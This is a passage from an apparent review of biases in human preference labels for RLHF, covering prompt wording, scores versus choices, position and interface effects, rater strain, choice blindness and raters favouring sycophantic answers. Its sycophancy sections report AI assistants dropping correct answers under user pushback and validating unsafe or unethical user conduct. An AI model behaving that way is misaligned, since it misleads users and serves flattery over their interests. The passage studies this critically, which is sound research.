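The two reactor prompts are more alike. Both ask how to use boron, which controls the reaction, to increase a reactor's output. One adds "ignoring alarms", and the other asks how to suppress the automatic shutdown. Suppressing the shutdown is arguably more dangerous, yet raters scored that prompt 15 points lower on average, and one person scored the two prompts 100 and 0. Few raters are likely to know much about boron control, so they may have judged each prompt by how alarming it sounded.

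The 16.7% also includes raters' ordinary inconsistency. Nobody in this analysis rated the same prompt twice, so the data can't show how many scores would have moved by 30 points without a change of wording. The averages are more informative. The mean for the app prompts moved by only one point, so increases and decreases roughly balanced, and averaging would remove nearly all of the effect. Scores moved in a common direction only for the reactor pair.

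Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people using two pairs of reworded prompts. The mean score moved by 17.7 points on average, and the change was significant for only one pair. But they report that only two participants, about 13%, changed any score by 15 points or more. Both figures can be right only if those two people changed their scores by very large amounts or almost everyone else's moved by just under 15 points, so the survey adds little.

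### Scores against choices

Some projects ask raters to choose between two answers, and others ask them to score each answer separately. Slovic and Lichtenstein's work on gambles gives a reason to expect these methods to produce different results. Suppose one ticket offers a 90% chance of $10 and another offers a 20% chance of $45. Both are worth $9 on average. Many people choose the safer ticket but, when asked to name a price for each, put a higher price on the riskier one. This is called a *preference reversal*. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the prize money, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. Far fewer people make the opposite reversal, so collecting more responses would not make the two methods agree.

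Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for something similar in judgements of AI answers. They took 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowdworkers scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and another thirteen chose the better answer in each pair or called them equal. For each pair, they combined three workers' judgements in each format into one verdict per format.

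| Verdict from scores against verdict from choices | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same answer preferred | 27.3% |
| Equal in both formats | 13.3% |
| Equal in one format only | 45.0% |
| Opposite answers preferred | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues report that the two formats disagreed on nearly 60% of pairs, but in most of those cases one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats picked opposite winners in 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

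That is still a lot of reversals, but different people worked in each format, so some would have happened without a change of format. As a rough baseline from the study, one worker's choices matched the majority of three others in the same format 62.7% of the time, giving half credit when only one side said "equal". By the same rule, the match between the two formats was 63.1%, so changing both the format and the people did not visibly lower agreement more than changing the people alone. This comparison slightly understates the effect of format, because a verdict from three workers should be steadier than one worker's. But verdicts assigned at random in the same proportions would match about 56% of the time across the two formats, so the main finding is that these workers agreed poorly in either format.

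Dsouza and Kovatchev avoided the problem by having the same students use both formats. The students' scores often disagreed with their own direct choices, but neither format was clearly more reliable. Two students agreed on 54% of pairs when the researchers inferred preferences from scores and 59% when the students chose directly, and kappa was almost the same (0.38 against 0.40). This is some evidence against the common belief that choosing between answers gives better data than scoring them.

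The pairs that students disagreed on most in one format overlapped by about a quarter with those they disagreed on most in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the format than on the pair. However, only two students judged each pair, so whether they disagreed was partly luck. That would make the overlap low even if some pairs were harder than others in both formats.

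Another experiment by Bansal and colleagues hints that the format shifts raters' judgments in the same direction, which neither of these comparisons can establish. They trained one reward model on choices and another on scores, with an AI model supplying the training labels. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts, and people compared the picks with answers from a stronger model.

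| How people judged the picks | Gain in win rate, reward model trained on choices | Gain in win rate, reward model trained on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two answers | 11.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Scoring each answer | 4.3 points | 5.0 points |

When people judged answers by choosing between them, training on choices appeared to give twice as large a gain over a randomly picked Alpaca answer as training on scores. When people judged by giving scores, the advantage disappeared. Random inconsistency should mostly average out over 553 prompts, so people who choose may be rewarding some quality that people who score do not. But each win rate has a margin of error of about four points, so chance could explain part of the pattern.

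It is also unclear what that quality would be. In the example in the study's abstract, people score denser answers higher but choose more accurate ones. But in one of the cases the researchers describe in detail, the people who chose preferred the dense answer and the people who scored marked it down. Nobody could correct for the effect unless its direction stayed the same from one case to the next.

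### Position, order and what is on the screen

A rater may lean slightly towards the answer on the left. One can add this to the Bradley–Terry model with a single extra term:

P(left answer chosen) = σ(r(left) − r(right) + b)

A positive b means that raters lean toward the answer on the left. With b = 0.3, the left answer wins 57% of comparisons between equally good answers. If a developer always puts a new model's answers on the left, the new model will seem better than an equally good rival, however many people vote. If software places the answers at random, each answer gets the advantage half the time, so the average returns to 50% and the shared lean only adds a little noise. When the answers' scores differ by 1, the lean with random placement lowers the better answer's share of votes only from 73.1% to 72.7%.

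To measure position bias (b) directly, researchers need to show raters the same pairs in both orders. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students preferred the answer in first position 43% of the time and the other 37% of the time. The researchers attribute this gap to quality, because the answers in first position also earned the top mark more often when students scored them alone (23% of the time against 16%). They did not swap the answers, so a small position bias could still contribute to the gap. The similarity study that reversed the order of its repeats can't settle the matter, because a rater who favors the answer on the left can still find two answers equally similar in either order.

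The order in which people see options can also affect their choices, as can irrelevant alternatives, according to psychological research that Ghafouri and colleagues review. This could be a particular problem when one person ranks many answers at once. An InstructGPT contractor who ranked nine answers produced 36 labels, and if they judged the rest against the first answer they read, that answer could have affected many of those labels. Shuffling the answers separately for each rater would help, but only if several people ranked the same set.

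Layout also includes the rater's tools. For *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) worked with six trained raters at Google who had spent six months picking the best of five summaries. The researchers asked them what was wrong with the interface and built a new one that was easier to read. When a rater clicked a word, the new interface highlighted every occurrence of it in the article and the summaries. Average kappa, a measure of agreement, fell from 0.59 to 0.46 with the new interface.

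Along with the new interface, raters got a harder task, ranking as many of the best summaries as they wished instead of picking one, and they had no experience with the tool. The pilot therefore can't isolate the effect of the layout. It does show that raters' opinions are a poor guide to whether a tool helps. All six said the highlighting was useful, but one never highlighted a word. Gooding and colleagues suggest that employees may feel obliged to praise a new tool.

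Kappa also doesn't show whether raters share a bias. Highlighting shared words could bias raters towards summaries that copy the article's wording, which might also raise agreement. The researchers did not look for this.

The driving game shows the clearest effect of a display. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed one group how many points each route had earned and another group how far each route fell short of the best possible play. A third group saw no numbers. Each group had about 40 people, more than in the wording experiments, and nobody told them to use the numbers. In both groups that saw numbers, choices moved in the same direction, towards the numbers shown (p < 0.01).

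The players' scores were accurate and relevant to the game, so relying on them was sensible. A developer collecting preference labels has no true measure of quality to display, but the interface may well show an answer's length or how many sources it cites. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test such displays. If raters rely on these figures as the players relied on their scores, every label would be biased towards answers that are longer or cite more sources.

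### Fatigue, practice and strain

In the Google pilot, agreement rose as the work went on. Average kappa over the last 100 items with the new interface was 0.52, compared with 0.46 overall, which suggests that the raters were learning to use it. Such learning could hide the effects of tiredness in a study that only compares early labels with late ones. Google also paid its raters by the day, regardless of output, so we can learn little from the pilot about raters who earn more by working faster.

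The evidence of fatigue from the driving game is indirect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to judge routes by a particular rule and then moved them to an unfamiliar game with spaceships. People who had learned to add up points kept doing so. People who had learned the harder rule, working out how far a route fell short of the best possible play, followed it no more closely than untrained people did. They also reported more trouble focusing, and the researchers suspect that the training had worn them out. But untrained people's judgments already largely matched the harder rule, so there was little room for improvement. The experiment did not vary tiredness, so it can't separate the two explanations.

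Raters' beliefs about the purpose of their work may also affect their labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who thought their answers would train a system sometimes answered against their own judgement to teach it a norm. If many raters share the norm, their labels will all shift towards it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress has a similar effect. Their idea is that a rater's preference depends on the state they are in, and that the share of labels favouring an answer is an average over the states in which raters worked:

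P(A over B) = sum over states s of P(s) × σ(r(A | s) − r(B | s))

Suppose raters compare two replies to an upset user, one that offers immediate comfort and one that is more measured. Say rested raters choose the comforting reply 40% of the time and strained raters choose it 65% of the time. If strained raters supply 20% of the labels, the comforting reply wins 45% of comparisons. If they supply 60%, it wins 55% and becomes the preferred answer. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only make the 55% estimate more precise, even if every rater worked independently.

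Shared conditions could also make labels less informative. If all the raters have a bad week at the same time, their labels are correlated, and n labels with a correlation of ρ carry only as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred labels carry about as much information as nine independent ones. If raters' states instead vary independently around a stable preference, the variation acts like ordinary noise.

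This is still a hypothesis that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not demonstrated in any preference data. They make five predictions and propose a plan for auditing publicly available models for signs of the effect. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain among data workers comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from comparing answers. Strain could still carry over if the same people move between these types of work.

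The cause would also be hard to identify by auditing finished models. A model may be quick to comfort its users because strained raters rewarded comfort, or because rested raters like it too. A more informative test would give the same raters the same pairs at the start and end of their shifts. For each pair, half the raters would see it first at the start of a shift, and the other half would see it first at the end. If the hypothesis about strain is right, choices late in the shift would move in one direction, not just become less consistent. Outside researchers can rarely check this in existing data, because public datasets often include timestamps but don't reliably identify the rater, and they seldom record breaks, workload or what the rater had just been reading.

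## Whether raters notice when their choice is swapped

Psychologists have tested whether people know, moments after making a choice, what they chose and why. They secretly replace the option a person picked with the one the person turned down. When people accept the replacement as their own choice, psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

### Faces and moral opinions

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

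Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when counting those they identified in an interview afterwards. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Of those who missed every swap, 84% believed they would notice such a trick.

Independent readers scored participants' explanations of swapped and unswapped choices about equally for emotion, detail and certainty. After a swap, some participants praised a feature that only the substituted face had. Others described the face they had originally chosen. One said "she smiled" about a substituted photograph of a solemn woman.

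People have stronger views on moral questions than on strangers' faces, but they also miss many swaps of their moral answers. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. When participants turned the page, a slip of paper came off and exposed reversed versions of some statements beside the original ratings. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden from mass surveillance of email now appeared to agree that it should be permitted. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, including two to reversed statements.

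Participants immediately noticed 34% of reversals when the statements were abstract principles and 49% when they concerned current issues. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with stronger opinions noticed more often, but they still missed 31% of reversals when their original rating was at either end of the scale.

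### Fifty raters and 200 swaps

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to preference labels. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each judged 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They read the conversation, saw both answers side by side and clicked on the one they thought was better. After ten of the choices, a new page showed a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and the rater had to explain why it was better. The page showed the answer the rater had picked for six of these pairs and the one they had rejected for the other four. It did not label the answer A or B, and raters could not see the two answers together again.

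Raters reported 18 of the 200 swaps, leaving 91% unreported. Wu gives a 95% interval of 86% to 94%. The interval should be slightly wider because the 18 reports came from 11 people, but most swaps would still go unreported.

One conversation asked why Lucifer is called the "morning star". A rater chose an answer explaining that people had come to associate Venus, which shines brightly in the morning, with the Devil. The next page showed the rejected answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The rater wrote that this answer "provides specific and accurate information", citing its claim about brightness.

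Wu sorted all 200 explanations by which answer they described.

| Type | What the rater wrote | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | Stated that the answer shown was not the one they chose | 18 | 9.0% |
| Recalled | Described the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Accepted | Described the substituted answer | 42 | 21.0% |
| Generic | Gave vague praise that could fit either, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

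The Lucifer explanation is in the accepted group, which is only about a fifth of the total. The recalled explanations suggest that those raters remembered something about their choice, whether or not they realised the page was wrong. The generic ones are almost no evidence of what the rater noticed.

AI raters did most of this sorting. Two of them separately judged whether each explanation reported a swap, and they agreed every time. Their task was simple because the human rater had to say explicitly that the answer was not theirs. A human rater who only criticised the answer shown was counted as not having detected the swap.

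The division into recalled, accepted and generic explanations is less certain. Four AI raters made the first classification, which Wu then checked manually. Three more AI raters reviewed the accepted group and reclassified 13 explanations. They did not review the other groups, so they could not catch explanations that had been wrongly left out of the accepted group.

### What the 91% measures

Raters clicked on their preferred answer before the swap. In ordinary labelling, the software would store that click, and a misleading page shown afterwards would not change it. The 91% therefore does not measure how many labels are wrong or how many would change on a retest. A rater could pick the better answer every time, make the same choices a week later, and still not object when a page shows the other answer as their choice.

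Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, found that people can miss swaps and still choose consistently. Their participants noticed at most a third of the swaps when choosing between faces. But when they saw the unswapped pairs again later in the session, they chose the same face 93% of the time. They may have remembered some of their earlier choices, since the interval was so short.

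Wu argues that it doesn't matter whether raters who said nothing had noticed the swap, because the training signal is equally corrupted either way. This is true only if the swapped answer becomes the stored label, for example through a software fault. Wu mentions one such fault, a scoring bug in the widely used preference dataset UltraFeedback. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. If a fault like this reversed raters' choices, a page asking them to explain the recorded answer would expose few of the errors.

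The experiment also made the swaps hard to spot. Raters had to remember which of two short, unfamiliar texts they had chosen, and the selection rules allowed pairs in which little more than a tenth of the characters differed. The raters' choices matched the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time, so many of the choices may have been close or careless, and a rater with little preference between two answers has little reason to object to a swap.

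Nobody told the raters to check the page for swaps. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most of their participants would have spotted the face swaps immediately if told to look for them. Wu also notes that professional labelling platforms often keep both answers on screen, so the share of unreported swaps could differ there.

### Noticing without saying so

Some people may notice a swap and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this by measuring people's pupils, which widen when they are surprised. In one experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, and in another, 23 people chose between faces. Each person saw eight swaps. The researchers later told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30 pairs.

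| | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Unreported swaps picked out afterwards | 83% | 29% |
| Unswapped pairs wrongly picked out | 3% | 9% |

In both experiments, pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary choices, even when participants did not report the swap. Ten people in the photograph experiment never reported a swap, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Most of those who reported only some swaps had at first thought they had pressed the wrong key. One participant was audibly surprised to see a picture they had not chosen, but then gave reasons for choosing it.

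Grassi and colleagues estimate that participants silently noticed 65.5% of the swaps they didn't report. The rate differed greatly between the two experiments, and 115 of the 135 swaps counted as silently noticed came from the photographs. Participants who picked out a swap afterwards may also not have noticed it at the time, because someone who remembers choosing one picture and explaining another can work out later that the pictures were swapped.

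This problem does not affect the pupil data, but a wider pupil does not prove conscious awareness. Grassi and colleagues cite another study in which pupils widened after unreported swaps, which the researchers attributed to mental effort. Johansson and colleagues had earlier described a then-unpublished study in which pupils widened only when participants detected the swap. It seems very likely that some participants notice swaps without reporting them, but how often this happens is uncertain and probably depends on the task.

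The share of swaps people report also depends on when researchers ask. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents reported about 10% of swaps at the time and 55% to 58% when asked afterwards.

Some of Wu's raters also seem to have noticed swaps without reporting them. Nine people who reported no swaps during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Including the 11 who reported at least one swap, 40% of raters showed some awareness. If every recalled explanation came from someone who had noticed the swap without reporting it, raters would have detected 87 of the 200 swaps (44%) rather than 18. That count could be too high, because some of them may have written from memory without reading the page closely. It could also be too low, because some who wrote generic praise may have noticed and carried on, since a paid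 rater may gain little by reporting an apparent software error.

### What a written reason proves

A developer might ask raters to explain their choices in order to check that they considered them carefully. But an explanation is useful evidence only if raters who did not think carefully tend to write worse ones. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, makes this precise:

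odds that the label was considered, after reading the reason = odds before × P(such a reason | considered) / P(such a reason | not considered)

Suppose raters carefully consider 80% of their labels, and give a plausible reason for 95% of those labels and 85% of the rest. Reading a plausible reason then raises the probability that a label was carefully considered from 80% to only about 82%, so a reviewer learns almost nothing from it.

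The swap experiments did not measure these probabilities for careless labels, but they show that people can write a plausible reason that played no part in their choice. In Wu's experiment, explanations written after unreported swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write, so checking length or writing time would not catch them. Reading the arguments might not help either. When Hall and colleagues asked independent readers to infer participants' positions from their spoken arguments, the readers' estimates tracked the reversed ratings at least as well as genuine ones.

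Unnoticed swaps do not prove that people invent all their reasons, a possibility that Johansson and colleagues raise but call a radical reading of their results. Specific details in an explanation carry some information. Among the unreported swaps in Wu's experiment, 111 explanations clearly described one of the two answers, and 69 of those described the answer the rater had originally chosen. A rater who cites a detail found in only one answer has probably read at least part of that answer, which generic praise does not show. Neither kind of explanation shows that the rater compared the two answers before choosing.

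### When a swap changes the next choice

A swap can also affect what people choose later. In a 2013 study, Johansson and colleagues had 40 people choose between faces, explain some of their choices and rate both faces. The participants then chose again from the same pairs, without swaps. They repeated their original choice on 93% of pairs that had not been swapped, but on only 57% of pairs that had. When they had not detected the swap, they repeated their original choice 44% of the time and chose the face they had originally rejected the other 56%.

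Since the experimenters swapped pairs at random, the difference between 93% and 57% is good evidence that the swaps had an effect. The comparison between detected and undetected swaps is weaker evidence, because people with weak preferences may both miss more swaps and change their minds more easily.

Participants also spent longer looking at the substituted face, which might have made it more appealing. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with two groups of 20 people. In one group, swaps lowered the repeat rate from 83% to 62%. In the other, participants knowingly held the rejected face for ten seconds, and the repeat rate was 78%, compared with 88% when they held the chosen face. Longer viewing may explain part of the effect in that experiment, although the researchers conclude that it cannot explain the effect. The two drops, of about 22 and 10 points, come from only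 60 pairs per condition, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

Johansson and colleagues think people infer their preferences partly from what they believe they chose. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) provides related evidence. People rejected an outcome they had wanted if they reached it through an incorrect action, and their later preferences changed as a result.

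If the same thing happens with AI answers, a rater who chooses almost at random, or clicks an answer by mistake, may come to prefer that answer and choose it again. Retest agreement would then partly measure the effect of the first choice and overstate how settled the preference was beforehand. Wu did not ask raters to judge the same pairs again, so the experiment cannot show whether this happens with preference labels.

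## Whether raters favour answers that agree with or flatter the user

Raters' explanations don't reliably show why they chose an answer, so researchers also infer the reasons from the choices. One suspected reason is that raters like answers that agree with the user. *Sycophancy* means agreeing with, validating or flattering a user who needs correction or a neutral reply. If most raters favour sycophantic answers, they share a bias.

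Researchers have used three kinds of test. Some studies have people rate more and less flattering answers, then compare the ratings. Others check whether the chosen answers in existing preference data agree with the user more than the rejected ones do. A few show raters a false answer that agrees with the user and a true one that corrects the user.

These tests concern raters, but models may also pick up sycophancy from other sources. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found sycophancy well established in three open models before any training on preferences. However, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that giving way when a user objects is largely absent from models that have had only their initial training on text.

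### Agreement as one feature among many

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, first tested five AI assistants trained partly on human feedback. The assistants often apologised and changed a correct answer when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The researchers then examined the helpfulness labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset to find out whether raters encourage this behaviour.

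They sampled 15,000 pairs of replies and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or better written. GPT-4 could favour A, favour B or call the two similar, which the researchers coded as +1, −1 or 0. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the rater's choice:

P(A over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ₁ is the code for the first feature and α₁ is its weight, and so on for the other features. This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the difference between the two scores calculated from named features.

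Two features measured agreement. One recorded which reply better matched the preferences, biases and beliefs the user had stated, and the other recorded which better matched those the user had implied. The researchers reported their combined effect because the data could not reliably separate the two. Matching the user was consistently among the strongest predictors of a rater's choice, although an assertive manner predicted choices better in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made raters more likely to choose a reply.

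Each feature had a modest effect, changing the probability of a reply being chosen by at most about six percentage points. A reply that matched the user better, and was otherwise equal, would therefore win at most about 56% of the time. Together, the features correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on pairs held back for testing. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data reached about 72%, so the features probably leave out little that a reward model could have used.

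Matching the user is not always sycophantic. If a vegetarian asks for dinner ideas, the regression counts a reply with meatless ones as matching the user, just as it counts a reply that endorses a user's false belief. The regression included truthfulness as a separate variable, but GPT-4 judged it and may have missed plausible falsehoods. The regression is good evidence that these raters favoured agreement of some kind, but it can't show how much of that agreement was unwarranted.

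### An agreeable falsehood against a correction

Sharma and colleagues tested unwarranted agreement more directly with 266 misconceptions. About half came from a podcast about health myths and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions meant to elicit common falsehoods from models. GPT-4 generated the rest. The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave that each was true. The easiest level includes the claim that 5G caused the coronavirus, and the hardest includes the claim that the sun is yellow when viewed from space.

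In each test, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. One reply agreed convincingly, while the other corrected the user and explained the mistake. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

To make the test difficult, the researchers generated 4,096 agreeing replies to each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The falsehoods that raters saw were therefore unusually persuasive, and ordinary sycophantic replies would probably fool fewer raters.

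It is also doubtful whether some of the hard items are misconceptions. One is the claim that the Weight Watchers programme is "sensible and long-standing", which is partly a matter of opinion, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of their misconceptions may be true. A rater who preferred a reply that agreed with such an item wasn't necessarily wrong.

The crowdworkers had not written the prompts, so they were not flattered by replies that agreed with the user. When they chose such a reply, it was most likely because its argument convinced them. A rater who believes a false argument and one who enjoys being told they are right would give the same label but need different remedies. A search engine might help the first rater but do little for the second.

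The reward model behind Claude 2, which learned helpfulness from human labels, gives some indication that corrections are more acceptable when they explain the mistake. It scored a reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction for 95% of misconceptions. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, and even for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher only 45% of the time. The bare corrections were also shorter, which may account for part of the difference.

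### Advice about the user's own conduct

People have more reason to want agreement when they ask whether they behaved well. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied advice about dealings with other people. According to a summary in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, AI systems validated users' actions more often than humans did, even when the behaviour was unsafe or unethical. Users could still prefer and trust the sycophantic advice. As the title of the 2026 paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues indicates, the advice also weakened people's intentions to act for others' benefit and made them more dependent on it.

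If people like advice that has these effects, their ratings are a poor measure of how good the advice is, even if the ratings are honest and consistent. Someone who has just argued with a friend may want comfort and give a high score because they received it. A developer who treats that score as a judgement of the advice will train a model to give more advice like it.

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked in preference data for *social sycophancy*, which means protecting a user's self-image to excess. According to Yang and colleagues, an AI judge records whether a reply emotionally validates the user, avoids giving direct guidance, or accepts the user's premise without challenge. Across four preference datasets, preferred replies had significantly higher rates of social sycophancy than rejected ones, but the differences were small.

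None of these three checks requires a correct answer, so researchers can apply them to open-ended advice. But without a correct answer to compare against, a reply that comforts someone who was treated badly can count the same as one that comforts the person who mistreated them. A small difference on such a measure could reflect raters' kindness, their preference for flattery, or both.

### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

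Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to separate deserved from undeserved agreement by judging the user's claim. They used the HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment datasets. Chatbot Arena contains votes by the public, who usually compare answers from two different models. In Community Alignment, people in five countries chose the best of four answers, for a project on how values differ.

The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. An AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, gave each claim one of seven labels: valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, based on religion or values, or unverifiable. It then scored each reply from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). A reply can score high without saying that the user is right. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks how vaccines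 cause autism, and a reply that calls the science "complex and still debated" counts as implicit agreement.

The paper's main measure is the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Pairs | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | More agreeable reply preferred, ties left out |
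|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points | 52% |

The most common result in every dataset was a tie, where both replies agreed with the user equally. Ties can't show whether raters prefer agreement, so the last column leaves them out. In the remaining pairs, raters in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena chose the reply that agreed more with the user 59% of the time. This is close to the limit of about 56% in Sharma and colleagues' regression, which held other qualities constant.

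In Community Alignment, raters chose a reply that was more agreeable than the other three in 5.3% of the sets of four. This is weak evidence about whether raters favour agreement unless we also know how often one reply was the most agreeable. If that was true of a fifth of the sets, a rater choosing at random would pick the most agreeable reply in 5% of all sets.

The gaps varied with the kind of claim the user had made.

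| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

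Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, because when the user is right, a reply that agrees is usually the better one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters generally prefer agreement.

Their counts of clear failures, where a reply challenged a valid claim or agreed with one that needed correcting, support this. In Chatbot Arena pairs where only one reply made an unwarranted challenge, voters preferred the other reply 74% of the time. Where only one reply agreed inappropriately, they preferred that reply 55% of the time. These voters seem to have disliked unjustified contradiction more than they liked unjustified agreement. In HH-RLHF the figures were 59% and 58%, so the two tendencies were about equally strong. Community Alignment's raters showed almost no preference for inappropriate agreement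 (50%).

The moral claims in Chatbot Arena fit the reassuring conclusion less well, because the gap there was larger for contested and invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. The set the researchers used to calibrate and check their grader includes an example of such a claim. A user's landlord ignored black mould for six months, the user's daughter fell ill, and the user plans to open several accounts to destroy the landlord's ratings. A good reply accepts the grievance but objects to the fake reviews, while a sycophantic one doesn't challenge the plan. The +23.4 suggests that Chatbot Arena voters tend to reward replies that go along with claims of this type. But the researchers' table has no row for valid moral claims, so the voters may like agreement on moral questions whether or not it is warranted.

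The size of these gaps is also uncertain, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues report only that each figure rests on more than 100 pairs. If the +23.4 came from 100 pairs, half of them tied, its 95% interval would extend about 13 points either way, which still excludes zero. The −2.3 in Community Alignment is much weaker evidence. Even if 70% of its pairs were tied, as in the full dataset, a gap that small would differ clearly from zero only with more than 2,000 pairs, so it is safer to read it as no visible preference than as a sign that raters punished unwarranted agreement.

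American raters in Community Alignment may be an exception to this lack of preference. They chose the more agreeable reply by a margin of 10.1 points on invalid factual claims, compared with 3.4 points on valid ones. The 10.1-point margin is based on 375 pairs, but each choice among four replies produces three pairs, so there were only about 125 separate decisions. The interval around that margin could therefore be as wide as 12 points either way.

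### How far to trust the AI grader

The grader classified both the validity of the user's claim and how each reply treated it. If it didn't recognise a claim as false, it would have counted a reply that endorsed the claim as appropriate agreement. The researchers also classed each conversation by its least valid claim, and users made more than two claims on average, so a conversation in the "invalid" group may contain other claims that deserved agreement.

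To check the grader, three of the researchers labelled 299 replies separately, discussed their disagreements and then settled their labels. The grader matched the majority label on 92% of the replies. In all 24 mismatches, the grader marked inappropriate agreement and the majority did not. It also matched expert labels on 93% of 99 further examples.

These checks covered yes-or-no judgements about single replies, whereas the main results depend on which of two replies is more agreeable. On that question, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and two other AI graders gave the same answer for only 54% to 61% of pairs, with kappas between 0.29 and 0.41. The gap was still positive in every dataset with all three graders, ranging from 7.1 to 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 to 10.2 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 to 3.4 in Community Alignment.

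Random grading errors would make a real preference look smaller. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable reply 65% of the time, but the grader misidentifies that reply in a fifth of untied pairs. The observed rate would be 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 59%, the same as in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The direction of the preference is therefore more certain than its size. Agreement among graders does less to rule out errors that all three share, such as accepting the same plausible falsehood.

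### Why the tests give different results

An experiment can make the replies in every pair differ in how much they agree with the user, but in ordinary preference data many pairs barely differ in this way. Suppose the replies differ in only 20% of pairs, and raters choose the more agreeable one in 75% of those. Across the whole dataset, raters will choose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one by 0.2 × (75 − 25) = 10 percentage points. The gap would be the same if every pair differed and raters chose the more agreeable reply 55% of the time. Raters could therefore strongly prefer agreeable replies in an experiment, while ordinary labels show only a weak preference overall.

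In ordinary pairs, the reply that agrees with the user also differs in other qualities. It may be better informed, because the user was right, or vaguer, because the model avoided the difficult part of the question. The gap overstates raters' preference for agreement if they reward the better information, and understates it if they mark down the vagueness. Sharma and colleagues tried to remove such effects by including the other qualities in their regression. Bhattacharjee and colleagues grouped pairs by the user's claim and did not adjust for other differences between the replies.

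The mix of conversations also differs. Of the examples the researchers kept, 92% in HH-RLHF involved factual claims, compared with 59% in Community Alignment. In Community Alignment, 37% included a claim about the user's character or abilities (an example could count under several headings). This mix can't explain the whole difference between the datasets, because on valid factual claims alone the gap was still about 14 points in HH-RLHF and 4 in Community Alignment. Language doesn't explain it either, because the gap was 0.7 points in the English part of Community Alignment alone.

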